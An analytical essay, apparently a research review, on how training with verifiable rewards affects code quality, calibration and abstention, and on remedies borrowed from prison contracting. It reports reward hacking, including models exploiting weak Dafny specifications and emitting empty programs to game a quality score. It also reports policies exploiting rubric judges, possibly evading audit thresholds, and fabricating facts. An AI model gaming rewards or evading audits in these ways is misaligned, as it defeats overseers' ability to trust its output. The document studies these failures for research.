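4. Successful hacks should increase most on problems that the starting model rarely solved. An even increase across easy and hard problems would count against the formula.

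5. Wang and Huang predict that the same starting model, given more tools, will get worse on the dimensions nobody scores. A test of the final result that prevented this would show that a single score can cover more than they allow.

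## What training on verifiable rewards does to quality it does not score

A fair test of the predictions about training must compare the same model before and after training, because two different models also differ in size, data and much else. It must assess the unscored quality with a measure that was not part of the reward. It must also rule out reward hacking, because code written to cheat its tests may also be unreadable, and a researcher who looked only at readability would mistake the cheating for shading.

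Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open-source models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that proves whether a program meets a formal specification. The reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models were hacking it by exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. (If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.) Tan then removed the weak specifications and let the models revise their work after reading the verifier's messages, and training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. The first run fits the prediction that hacks spread most where success without hacking is rare, although a single total can't show whether they spread faster on hard problems than on easy ones.

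Few studies of AI-written code come close to a fair test of what training does to quality it does not score. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve such code beyond correctness. Of the 124 that trained the model, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve. Studies that train a model to write faster code, for example, rarely report whether people can still read it. Kadam used a language model to extract these data and then reviewed its decisions, and a second coder disagreed with about a fifth of the entries in a sample. But even if 30 studies had measured other qualities, rather than 15, about three quarters of the training studies would not have.

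### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether developers would accept such code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches from five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know who or what had written each patch. They approved only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR scaled the models' results to account for this. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

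The faults included poor style, verbose code, bugs that the tests had missed, and changes that broke other parts of the project. Poor style resembles the margarine cake, but the bugs are failures of correctness, which better tests could have caught.

Models with similar test results differed considerably in quality. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 problems, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the newly passing ones had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more problems than Opus, and its main improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 but wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models. METR can't say what caused these differences; some developers, for instance, may have rewarded code quality directly. The models also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor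 would get, and the newest is from 2025.

Kadam tested thirteen models, including the leading ones of October 2026. Models that solved more programming-contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability faults (a correlation of −0.96) and did better on a test that requires code to both work and be secure (0.95). These correlations suggest that quality improves along with correctness, but they don't show that training on correctness improves quality. Three models solved 22 to 28 percent of the contest problems, while the other ten solved 41 to 70 percent, and a gap that wide can account for much of a correlation. The maintainability counts also include faults in failing programs.

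Security lagged behind functionality on larger projects. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks in real code repositories, the leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests. Other faults appear only with time, so developers find them late, as with faulty wiring behind plaster. Kadam describes another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, in which 15 agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the structure of the code deteriorated in 77 percent of the runs.

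Code speed was only weakly correlated with correctness in Kadam's tests (0.22). *RLPF* (2026), which proposes a reward for speed, offers a reason: training on correctness doesn't teach a model to prefer the faster of two correct programs. If fast and slow programs pass equally often, the covariance of speed and reward is zero, so the formula also predicts no change in speed.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) comes closer to a fair test, because it compares one coding model before and after training on correctness alone. Its first-attempt success rate on 270 unseen tasks rose from 35.2 to 39.6 percent. The reward didn't score how well the model checked code, but the precision of its checks rose from 26.8 to 28.5 percent and its accuracy on correct alternative solutions rose from 60 to 64 percent. Changes this small may be noise, but they give no sign of a decline. Adding a score for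 checking to the reward raised precision to 38.4 percent, about seven times the gain from training on correctness alone.

### Confidence in answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the known one and 0 otherwise, which leaves little room for hacking. Before and after training, they asked the model to state its confidence in each answer.

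The main measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model gives a confidence of 90 percent and is right 60 percent of the time, the error is 0.30.

| Questions | Stage | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | After training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
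| Six other question sets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other question sets | After training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

Training seems to have raised the model's average confidence from about 93 percent to nearly 100 percent on both HotpotQA and the other questions. The last column estimates this confidence by adding the calibration error to the accuracy, which assumes that the model is overconfident at every level. The calibration error increased on the other questions, and it fell on HotpotQA only because the model got many more answers right.

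The confidence also became useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before training, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one in 54 percent of random pairs, hardly better than chance. After training, the figure was 50 percent on both kinds of question.

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics problems. The calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones went from slightly better than chance (56 percent) to slightly worse (47 percent).

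The researchers attribute the overconfidence to the reward, which is the same for a lucky guess and a well-founded answer. The covariance formula can't be used to confirm this, because it describes changes in the mix of outputs produced during training, and this model gave no confidence figures until the researchers asked for them afterwards. The overconfidence must have carried over from some other change in how the model answered.

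### Willingness to say "I don't know"

The formula predicts that training reduces abstentions and wrong answers by the same proportion, because a right-or-wrong reward gives both a zero. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, answers wrongly 50 percent of the time and says "I don't know" 30 percent of the time. If training makes right answers six times as likely relative to the rest, the share of right answers rises to 60 percent, while wrong answers and abstentions both halve, to 25 and 15 percent. If the model never gets a question right, the formula predicts no change in how often it abstains on that question or answers it wrongly.

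Experiments have given worse results than that. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Song and colleagues (2025) in which refusals often collapsed after training and confident answers replaced them. For that to happen on questions the model can't answer, habits it learned on other questions have to carry over.

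Tu and colleagues also made their own comparison on factual questions. The table gives accuracy and calibration error only for questions that all the compared models attempted, so that a model doesn't look worse for attempting harder questions. The number of these questions differs between model families.

| Model | Questions without an answer | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
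| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen 14B, trained by imitation | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen 32B, trained by imitation | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

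The Qwen figures don't support blaming the reward alone. Models trained to imitate worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 left almost as few questions unanswered as those trained with reinforcement learning, and their calibration was slightly worse. Their tendency to answer may have come from R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues accept that these problems aren't unique to verifiable rewards.

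DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than V3. Its accuracy on the shared questions was 7 points higher, and the same calculation as before puts its average confidence at about 66 percent, compared with 77 percent for V3. It was still overconfident, but much less so. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the reward may not have caused the improvement.

Tu and colleagues count a question as unanswered if they can't extract an answer from the output. The count therefore includes answers in the wrong format as well as admissions of ignorance. Training that only taught a model to format its answers would lower the count and make the model seem less cautious.

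Whether abstaining less is a problem depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is little in a pub quiz but can be serious in a pharmacy. At 17 percent accuracy, answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Sound reasoning and varied solutions

A pass/fail score for the final answer doesn't check the reasoning before it. Tu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that models may repeat flawed steps, or reach an answer that doesn't match their reasoning, even as their accuracy rises. Such a reward should still help reasoning more than it helps most other unscored qualities, because sound reasoning usually makes a right answer more likely.

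There is some evidence that training on verifiable rewards improves reasoning even when only the answer is scored. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also valid. Training often produced a larger gain by this standard than on answers alone. But Tu and colleagues associate the larger gains with training that rewards the reasoning process, in which case the reasoning was scored. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer.

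Researchers have argued more about the variety of a model's solutions, which they often measure by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 100 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10 to 50 percent. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the original model would have about a 97 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model would still solve only one.

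When Yue and colleagues (2025) gave starting and trained models equal numbers of attempts, the gap between them often shrank. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find. Tu and colleagues also cite findings that outputs can collapse towards one dominant style from the model's original training.

Other researchers have found that training can extend what a model can solve. *ProRL* describes a method that trains for longer and periodically resets the comparison with the starting model, and it reports solutions that sampling the starting model did not produce. The largest gains came on problems where that model had struggled. He et al. (2025) got a wider range of proofs by giving extra reward to unlikely correct ones, but that changes the reward and so doesn't show what a plain pass/fail score does. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*,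 training on correctness alone raised the share of tasks solved within eight attempts from 51.1 to 56.7 percent, so first-attempt success improved without a loss of variety, at least up to eight attempts.

The covariance formula predicts that training will not change the mix of correct answers to a problem or make any problem harder, so it does not account for loss of variety. According to He and colleagues, one reason real training departs from the formula is that GRPO, the algorithm Damani and colleagues used, tends to reinforce correct answers that were already likely. A rare but elegant proof can therefore become rarer relative to a common one, even though both earn full marks.

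### What shorter outputs lose

Under a length penalty, with a reward of v − bL, a passage increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of passing by more than b times its length. If b is 0.001 per word, a 50-word passage has to raise that chance by more than 5 percentage points. A plan at the start of an answer might do that, but an explanation after the code is complete can't, because nothing written there changes whether the code passes. The penalty should therefore remove explanations meant for the reader before it removes working that helps the model.

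As far as Kadam could find, no one has tested this prediction for code. Researchers have documented how training changes the length of outputs, but none of the studies in the review measured how that affects code quality. Kadam mentions work by Xue and colleagues in which reasoning models could often drop a modest number of steps and still solve standard programming tasks. That result concerns the pass rate, and doesn't show whether the shorter answers were harder to check or explained less.

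Training without a length penalty also affects length. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that GRPO artificially lengthens outputs, especially wrong ones. In its original form, the algorithm averages the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words, so long wrong answers are penalized less per word than short ones. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per word in a 100-word answer but 0.001 in a 1,000-word one. If a developer then adds a length penalty, it may first undo this bias and only later cut anything useful.

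Shorter outputs may also be better or worse in ways that the reward doesn't score, even if the pass rate stays the same. Tu and colleagues report that long reasoning gives attackers more chances to bypass a model's safeguards and can reveal private information from the prompt. Models also find it harder to follow formatting instructions as their outputs grow. But developers can use the reasoning to audit a model, so cutting it may make misconduct harder to detect.

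### How much of the cost is bad measurement

Tu and colleagues argue that researchers overstate the benefits of verifiable rewards and overlook some of the drawbacks. They accept that the method works on tasks a program can check, but want researchers to treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until they have accounted for three sources of error. A trained model may get more attempts than the model it is compared with. Its score may rise because it now answers questions it used to decline. Or it may have seen the test problems before.

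To examine the first problem, they reran seven trained models under uniform conditions and averaged the scores from 32 attempts at each question. The largest discrepancy was for Open-RS3-1.5B, which scored 30.9 percent on the AIME-24 mathematics competition, compared with the 46.7 percent its developers had reported.

Most of the other discrepancies were much smaller. In 6 of the 14 comparisons, the rerun gave a higher score than the developers had reported, and the median overstatement was 1.3 points. Chance and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points, and only three of the nine AIME comparisons differed by more than 5. The reruns cover only trained models, so by themselves they don't show how much each model gained over its starting point. They are good evidence that scores depend on how a model is tested, but weaker evidence that the gains aren't real.

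The contamination test is more convincing. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80 percent of a problem and checked whether they could complete it and give the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58 percent of the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, but for none in AIME-2025. A Llama model did so for only 2.8 percent of MATH-500. The Qwen model had probably been trained on many of the older problems. This also matters for the argument about variety, because a starting model that has memorized an answer may produce it within a few dozen attempts without being able to solve the problem.

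Bad measurement can also make training appear to reduce quality when it didn't. Tu and colleagues mention reports that reasoning models' performance collapses on very complex puzzles, but some of those failures occurred because the models reached their output limit or the puzzles had no solution.

Kadam trained Gemma 4 31B with a reward for passing tests and avoiding faults that code-analysis tools detect. The training lowered its score on HumanEval+, an older coding benchmark, from 96.1 to 88.3 percent. On contests held after the model's training data ended, its score went from 27.7 to 28.1 percent, although the trained model had four attempts and the original only one. The original may have remembered some of the older problems, or may have had little room to improve on them. Testing only on HumanEval+ would have shown a decline that the results on newer problems don't confirm.

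Unequal numbers of attempts can't explain the overconfidence in Damani and colleagues' experiment. They tested the same model on the same questions, and its confidence rose on questions where its accuracy had barely changed.

To prevent such errors, Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reporting results. Researchers would give both models the same number of attempts, repeat each test with at least three random seeds, and report accuracy, abstention and calibration. They would also test whether any AI judge's scores change when its prompt changes, and include at least one benchmark that shows no sign of contamination. Much of this would improve the evidence on confidence, but the standard doesn't measure whether code has become less secure or harder to maintain. A developer could therefore meet it and still miss the faults that METR's maintainers found.

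### Correlation with passing in the starting model

None of the before-and-after comparisons above reports how strongly the unscored quality correlated with passing before training, though Damani and colleagues' figures show that the correlation was weak for confidence. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests how one might measure this correlation for code.

METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. About 38 percent of its attempts passed the tests written by human developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge, though they estimated that the passing patches needed only 26 minutes of further work on average. The model never saw the tests, and METR checked that no patch contained special cases to satisfy them, so reward hacking doesn't explain the faults.

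| Fault | Among 11 patches that failed | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from basic correctness, quality was about the same in both groups. If that pattern held generally, further training on the tests would leave these faults roughly as common as before. For example, the "other problems" in the last row would fall from 60 percent of all patches to 50 percent once every patch passed. But four passing patches are far too few to rely on, since each one changes the result by 25 percentage points. The patches also come from different issues, and the covariance has to hold within each issue.

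If half of the patches that pass tests are unacceptable, as METR's later finding about maintainers suggests, training on tests has failed to make all passing code acceptable. But it may not have made the code worse, because the patches that passed before training might have been just as bad. In that case, users would still have reason to complain, but weakening the incentive to pass tests wouldn't help them.

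Correlation with passing is therefore consistent with the fall in abstention on questions that a model can sometimes answer, and with the weak link between correctness and speed. It doesn't explain why confidence rose on unfamiliar questions or why some correct solutions displaced others. Those results depend on habits carrying over between tasks and on the details of the algorithm, both of which the formula leaves out.

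A developer could test the formula on code fairly easily. The developer would sample several dozen solutions to each problem from the starting model and have reviewers rate their readability without knowing which ones passed the tests. The developer would then train the model on the tests alone and have reviewers rate its new solutions the same way. To test Wang and Huang's prediction about tools, the developer would also train the same starting model once with a few tools and once with many.

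## Ways to protect unmeasured quality, in contracts and in training

A developer whose model writes unreadable code can start scoring readability, just as a government can start paying prisons for reducing reoffending. Either could instead weaken the incentive that causes the harm, inspect a random sample of the work, require its own approval of the work, or let users choose. These remedies differ mainly in who has to recognise good work and when.

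### Scoring the missing quality

American prison contracts mostly specify inputs and activities, such as guard training. Volokh (2014), in *Prison Accountability and Performance Measures*, argues that governments should pay for outcomes instead, such as safety inside the prison and low reoffending after release. Few governments have tried this. Up to 5 percent of the payment in one federal contract, for the Taft prison, depended on performance. At Peterborough in England, extra payments began once the share of prisoners reconvicted within a year was 7.5 percent below that of a matched group, and stopped growing once it was 13 percent below. Under such a scheme, a prison that expects to achieve only a 3 percent reduction earns nothing extra for trying, so Volokh prefers payments that rise with every improvement.

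He also shows that bonuses and penalties have nearly the same effect. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, and a firm can deliver 5 at a cost of $35 per prisoner per day. With a bonus of $1 per point, the firm can bid $30. With a penalty of $1 for each point below 10, it has to bid $40. Either way, the government pays $35, and the firm receives $1 more for each extra point of quality.

The buyer's main decision is therefore how much to pay for each point on a performance measure, and Volokh doubts that surveys or house prices can be used to work out the value of preventing a crime. The buyer must also decide what to measure. One well-known index of prison quality has a few hundred measures but none of rehabilitation, because its designer thinks prisons exist to punish.

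Paying for one outcome can harm another that isn't measured. A bonus for low reoffending will improve prison conditions if humane treatment makes prisoners less likely to reoffend, but it could make conditions worse if harsh treatment deters them. The seller must also be unable to manipulate the measure. Arrests are a reasonable measure for prisons, which have little influence over whether the police arrest their former inmates, but a bad one for probation officers, who can lower the number by supervising people less closely.

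In training, developers can score qualities that a program can't check by giving another model a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with asking a model for a single overall rating. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The larger gain came on the test that most resembled the training, since HealthBench also uses rubrics.

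*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that weak judges gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or only hinted at something it should have stated. Policies exploited these mistakes more as training went on. Stronger judges reduced the problem but couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they didn't.

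*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training, so that the criteria used to score the policy keep changing. If all criteria count equally and are equally likely to be dropped, an answer's average score is proportional to its score on the full rubric. Any benefit must then come from how the variation affects training. The method can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

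### What code-quality rewards achieved

A developer who scores quality must keep scoring correctness as well. Kadam found gaming in every family of techniques that relied on a single automatic measure of code quality. In one case, a policy rewarded only for quality learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no faults. The experiment comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, who then changed the reward to

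r = α·(quality) + (1 − α)·(share of tests passed)

where quality is 1 if an analysis program finds no faults and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight on quality. Code that doesn't run scores −1. Models trained this way generally did better than the alternatives on correctness and quality together. The exception was the smallest model on one of the security benchmarks, where imitating safe solutions worked slightly better. But Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same kind of analysis program that set the reward.

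An average also rewards useless code. With α at one half, a function that does nothing but triggers no warnings scores 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but triggers one warning. A developer can prevent this by rewarding only code that both passes the tests and triggers no warnings, which is how Kadam trained two Gemma models. The table compares the larger one with the original. Both had four attempts at each task, and the same procedure chose the best attempt.

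| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Programs with a security warning | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| Complexity per function (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| AI judge's rating out of 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| Programs that work and are secure, CWEval benchmark | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Programs that work and are secure, BaxBench benchmark | 40.1% | 38.2% |

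The training removed warnings, but there is little sign that it improved anything else. Only the first two differences exceed the margin of error, and both come from the kind of tool that set the reward. The last two rows, which rely on tests and attempted attacks, show no clear improvement. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced the code rated the two trained models' programs 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26.

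Speed is easier to score because a computer can time a program directly. In *RLPF*, 36.6 percent of the correct programs from a model trained on correctness alone were no faster than the baseline. Adding speed to the reward cut this to 15.0 percent. The comparison used one random seed, but the difference is large.

### Weakening the incentive

A buyer who can't score quality can reduce the reward for whatever competes with it. In the earlier example of a seller whose tasks were substitutes, moving from a fixed price to an even split of costs raised quality from 0.13 to 0.47 and reduced cost-saving effort from 0.93 to 0.27.

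Volokh accepts this remedy for the extreme case of a vital task that nobody can measure. In less extreme cases, the choice depends on how good the work already is. Paying teachers according to test scores can do a lot of harm at a good school, but little at one that teaches neither facts nor critical thinking well.

The equivalent in training is to penalise distance from the starting model, or to stop training early. Under a plain pass/fail score, this protects less than it seems to. In mix A, the earlier example in which careful code passes less often, stopping when 60 percent of outputs pass keeps 42 percent of outputs careful, compared with 25 percent when training continues until all outputs pass. But only 15 percent of outputs are both careful and correct at the early stop, compared with 25 percent at the end, so the extra careful code preserved by stopping early doesn't work.

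Admitting ignorance is a partial exception, because it scores zero but is useful. The earlier model starts with 20 percent right answers, 50 percent wrong answers and 30 percent abstentions. Stopping training at 40 percent right instead of 60 leaves abstentions at 22.5 percent instead of 15, but also leaves wrong answers at 37.5 percent instead of 25.

Restraint helps more when the reward penalizes something, such as length, that strong training reduces too far. The table uses mix B again, where careful code passes more often but loses 0.2 of reward to a length penalty.

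| Strength of training, 1/τ | Outputs that pass | Outputs that pass and are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 91% | 57% |
| 10 | 100% | 29% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% |

Here, giving up 9 points of pass rate raises the share of outputs that are both correct and careful from 29 to 57 percent. Dropping the length penalty and training fully would raise that share to 75 percent, if the developer can accept longer outputs.

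All of this assumes the starting model was often careful. A penalty for moving away from a model that writes poor documentation preserves poor documentation. Cost-sharing has the same limit when the seller has no motive of its own to provide quality.

The experimental evidence for restraint in training is modest. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models against a learned reward model and used two larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. In an exploratory run with a very weak distance penalty, quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. With two much stronger penalties, it fell by at most 0.007. In a run with their usual penalty, quality levelled off at step 370 of 600, so stopping there would have saved computing time but not produced a better model.

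### Inspecting at random

A buyer who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample and fine the seller for any violations it finds. Suppose a caterer saves $100 by using margarine instead of butter. A 2 percent chance of a $5,000 fine and a 20 percent chance of a $500 fine both cost the caterer $100 on average. In Gary Becker's economic model of crime, the two deter equally, at least for someone who is indifferent to risk.

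Buyers have practical reasons to prefer the smaller fine. Volokh notes that terminating a prison contract is so drastic that governments rarely do it, and he recommends graduated penalties. He also prefers random drug tests to tests based on suspicion, because prison staff decide who looks suspicious.

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction in training. They call the part of a score that true quality doesn't support "rent", but "unearned score" avoids confusion with information rent. Without audits, the policy received the learned reward model's score. They audited each output with probability p, and an audited output instead received

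true quality − F·(unearned score above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. They kept p·F at 1, so that rarer audits carried proportionally larger fines.

Suppose an output has a score of 2 and a true quality of 1, and the tolerance is 0.5. The unearned score is 1, of which 0.5 is subject to the fine. If 20 percent of outputs are audited and F = 5, an audited output scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If 2 percent are audited and F = 50, it scores 1 − 25 = −24. The average fine across all such outputs, audited or not, is 0.5 in both cases.

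Each run lasted 600 steps. Two AI judges from another model family then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

| Outputs audited | Size of fine, F | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| About 8%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |
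| All | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small fines did better than rare audits with large ones. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from raising the share of outputs audited from 2 to 5 percent, so auditing more than that may add little.

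Part of the explanation is noise. Training used 512 outputs at each step, so a 2 percent audit checked about ten of them, and a few enormous fines dominated the update. Becker's argument that the average fine is what matters holds in the formula for ideal training, which depends only on the average reward, but real training learns from small samples.

Audits also replace some misleading scores with true quality, which could have produced the gain without fines. The run with 5 percent audits and no fines tested this. It improved on no audits by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with fines, so the fines seem to account for about two thirds of the gain.

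The targeted audits checked outputs that one reward model scored much higher than another did. They achieved the best result short of checking everything, but the policy's outputs changed so much that the share audited rose from a planned 5 percent to 8.2 percent. Per audit, they were no more effective than random ones. The policy may also have learned to keep its outputs just below the threshold that triggered an audit. There were 3.7 percent more outputs just below it than expected, but the difference from the run with random audits could be due to chance.

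These results concern learned reward models, and the policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A test suite doesn't overrate a program in quite the same way, so a developer would have to audit for something else, such as readability. If audits in mix A reduced the reward for unreadable code that passes its tests by an average of 0.2, then at 1/τ = 5 the share of outputs that are both correct and careful would rise from 25 to 47 percent and the pass rate would fall by about 1 point, which early stopping couldn't come close to achieving.

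The obstacle to auditing is the inspector's time. A run of this size produces 307,200 outputs. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each program, auditing 2 percent would take 1,024 hours and auditing 20 percent would take 10,240. Wang and colleagues used larger models as auditors, which takes far less human time but works only for qualities those models can judge.

### Keeping the right of approval

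A buyer can insist on approving changes, as the warden does in Brazil's outsourced prisons. But in Hart and colleagues' model, a manager who needs permission has less reason to look for good ideas. Human review of an AI system's output before use doesn't cause this problem, because the review happens after training and the system has no savings to lose. The right of approval is therefore more attractive for AI systems than for contractors, although reviewing output after training doesn't improve what the system writes.

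Reviewers catch faults that automatic checks miss, as METR's maintainers did. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55 percent of code revisions that had passed an automatic analyser.

If a review takes 20 minutes and reviewers reject half of the patches, they spend 40 minutes for each patch they accept. A programmer who could write the patch in 30 minutes would save time by not using the model. Reviewers also disagree. The two people who rated code for Kadam had an agreement of 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the same patch may pass or fail depending on who reads it.

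Reviewers can't see every fault. Suppose 40 percent of working patches have a security hole, and reviewers notice a quarter of the holes and approve everything else. A third of the approved patches will still be insecure. If the developer also uses approvals as a reward, approval becomes another imperfect score, and training will favour any hidden fault that tends to accompany it.

A right to refuse is also of little use without an alternative. Volokh recommends that governments own prison buildings so that they can credibly threaten to replace the operator. Similarly, a company that has dismissed its programmers can reject the model's code, but it has nobody left to write a replacement.

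### Letting users choose

Customers who can recognise quality and go elsewhere give sellers a reason to provide it, even if the contract doesn't describe it. The government is a private prison's customer and can consider past results when it awards the next contract. Volokh mentions the Avon Park Youth Academy, a youth facility in Florida whose only reward for low reoffending was the renewal of its contract.

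Buyers still have to judge quality when operators compete. Volokh favours letting public and private operators bid for the same prisons, but operators can try different methods only if the buyer can compare the likely results. When Ohio sold a prison to a private operator, it instead required bidders to copy the state's staffing, policies and food, and to save at least 5 percent. This protected the inputs but left bidders little room to propose a better way to run the prison.

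Developers of AI systems can learn from users' choices, which reflect qualities that nobody has listed in a rubric, but also whatever users like for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues examined three public series of models at successive stages of training. The share of answers with headings, lists and similar formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points when training on preferences began, then stayed flat during training on verifiable rewards, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on formatting.

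The model that predicts users' preferences during training can also get them wrong. Wang and colleagues used the two larger reward models in place of users and trained small reward models to predict the larger models' choices. The larger models gave much lower scores to answers that repeated a user's mistake, but the small ones scored them about the same as other answers. One small model also rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it made up facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in at least 97 percent of tests. Another small model rewarded signs of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67 or 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model.

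Users may not know the quality of what they are choosing. Kadam describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Repeat purchase wouldn't correct this mistake until someone attacked the code. By then, the users may have forgotten which model wrote it, or the developer may have replaced that model.

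Choice also fails when the customer benefits from harming someone else. Volokh warns that a state might pay a prison only for preventing crimes within the state's own borders. The prison could then earn its bonus by finding former inmates jobs in other states, and the state would be satisfied. Similarly, a spammer is satisfied with a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, but the people who receive them have no say in the choice of model.

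### Which remedy suits which quality

Random inspection suits quality that takes a lot of effort to measure but that an expert can recognise on sight, such as readable code or a clean prison. The buyer should inspect often enough for moderate fines to deter poor work. If experts are too expensive, an automatic judge can audit the training while experts check a small sample of its decisions. Scoring everything makes sense only when the quality is easy to measure and the measure is hard to manipulate, as with the speed of a program.

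An inspector can't see quality that is slow to appear, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or whether code will be easy to change next year. A contract can hold back part of the payment until the result is known, as at Peterborough. Volokh warns that the risk of not being paid may drive away small firms and nonprofits, and suggests making only part of the payment depend on results.

A developer could simulate a year of maintenance during training by having the model write a program, asking for several later changes, and basing part of the reward on whether those changes work. Asking for good code at the start may not be enough. Kadam reports that in SlopCodeBench, the benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, such instructions improved the initial code but didn't slow its decline in quality.

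Some qualities, such as clarity in an explanation or tact with a nervous customer, are impossible to specify but easy to recognise. The recipient's choice is a good guide to them if the recipient also bears the consequences, but a right of approval is safer if other people do. Neither remedy works well for security, because most users and many reviewers can't see how secure the code is, so the developer needs specialists who try to break it.

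If nobody can recognise the quality in time to act on it, the buyer can only weaken the incentives that compete with it, by sharing the contractor's costs, and choose a contractor with a reputation for caring about the work. Similarly, a developer training a model can remove unnecessary length penalties and start with a model that already has good habits.
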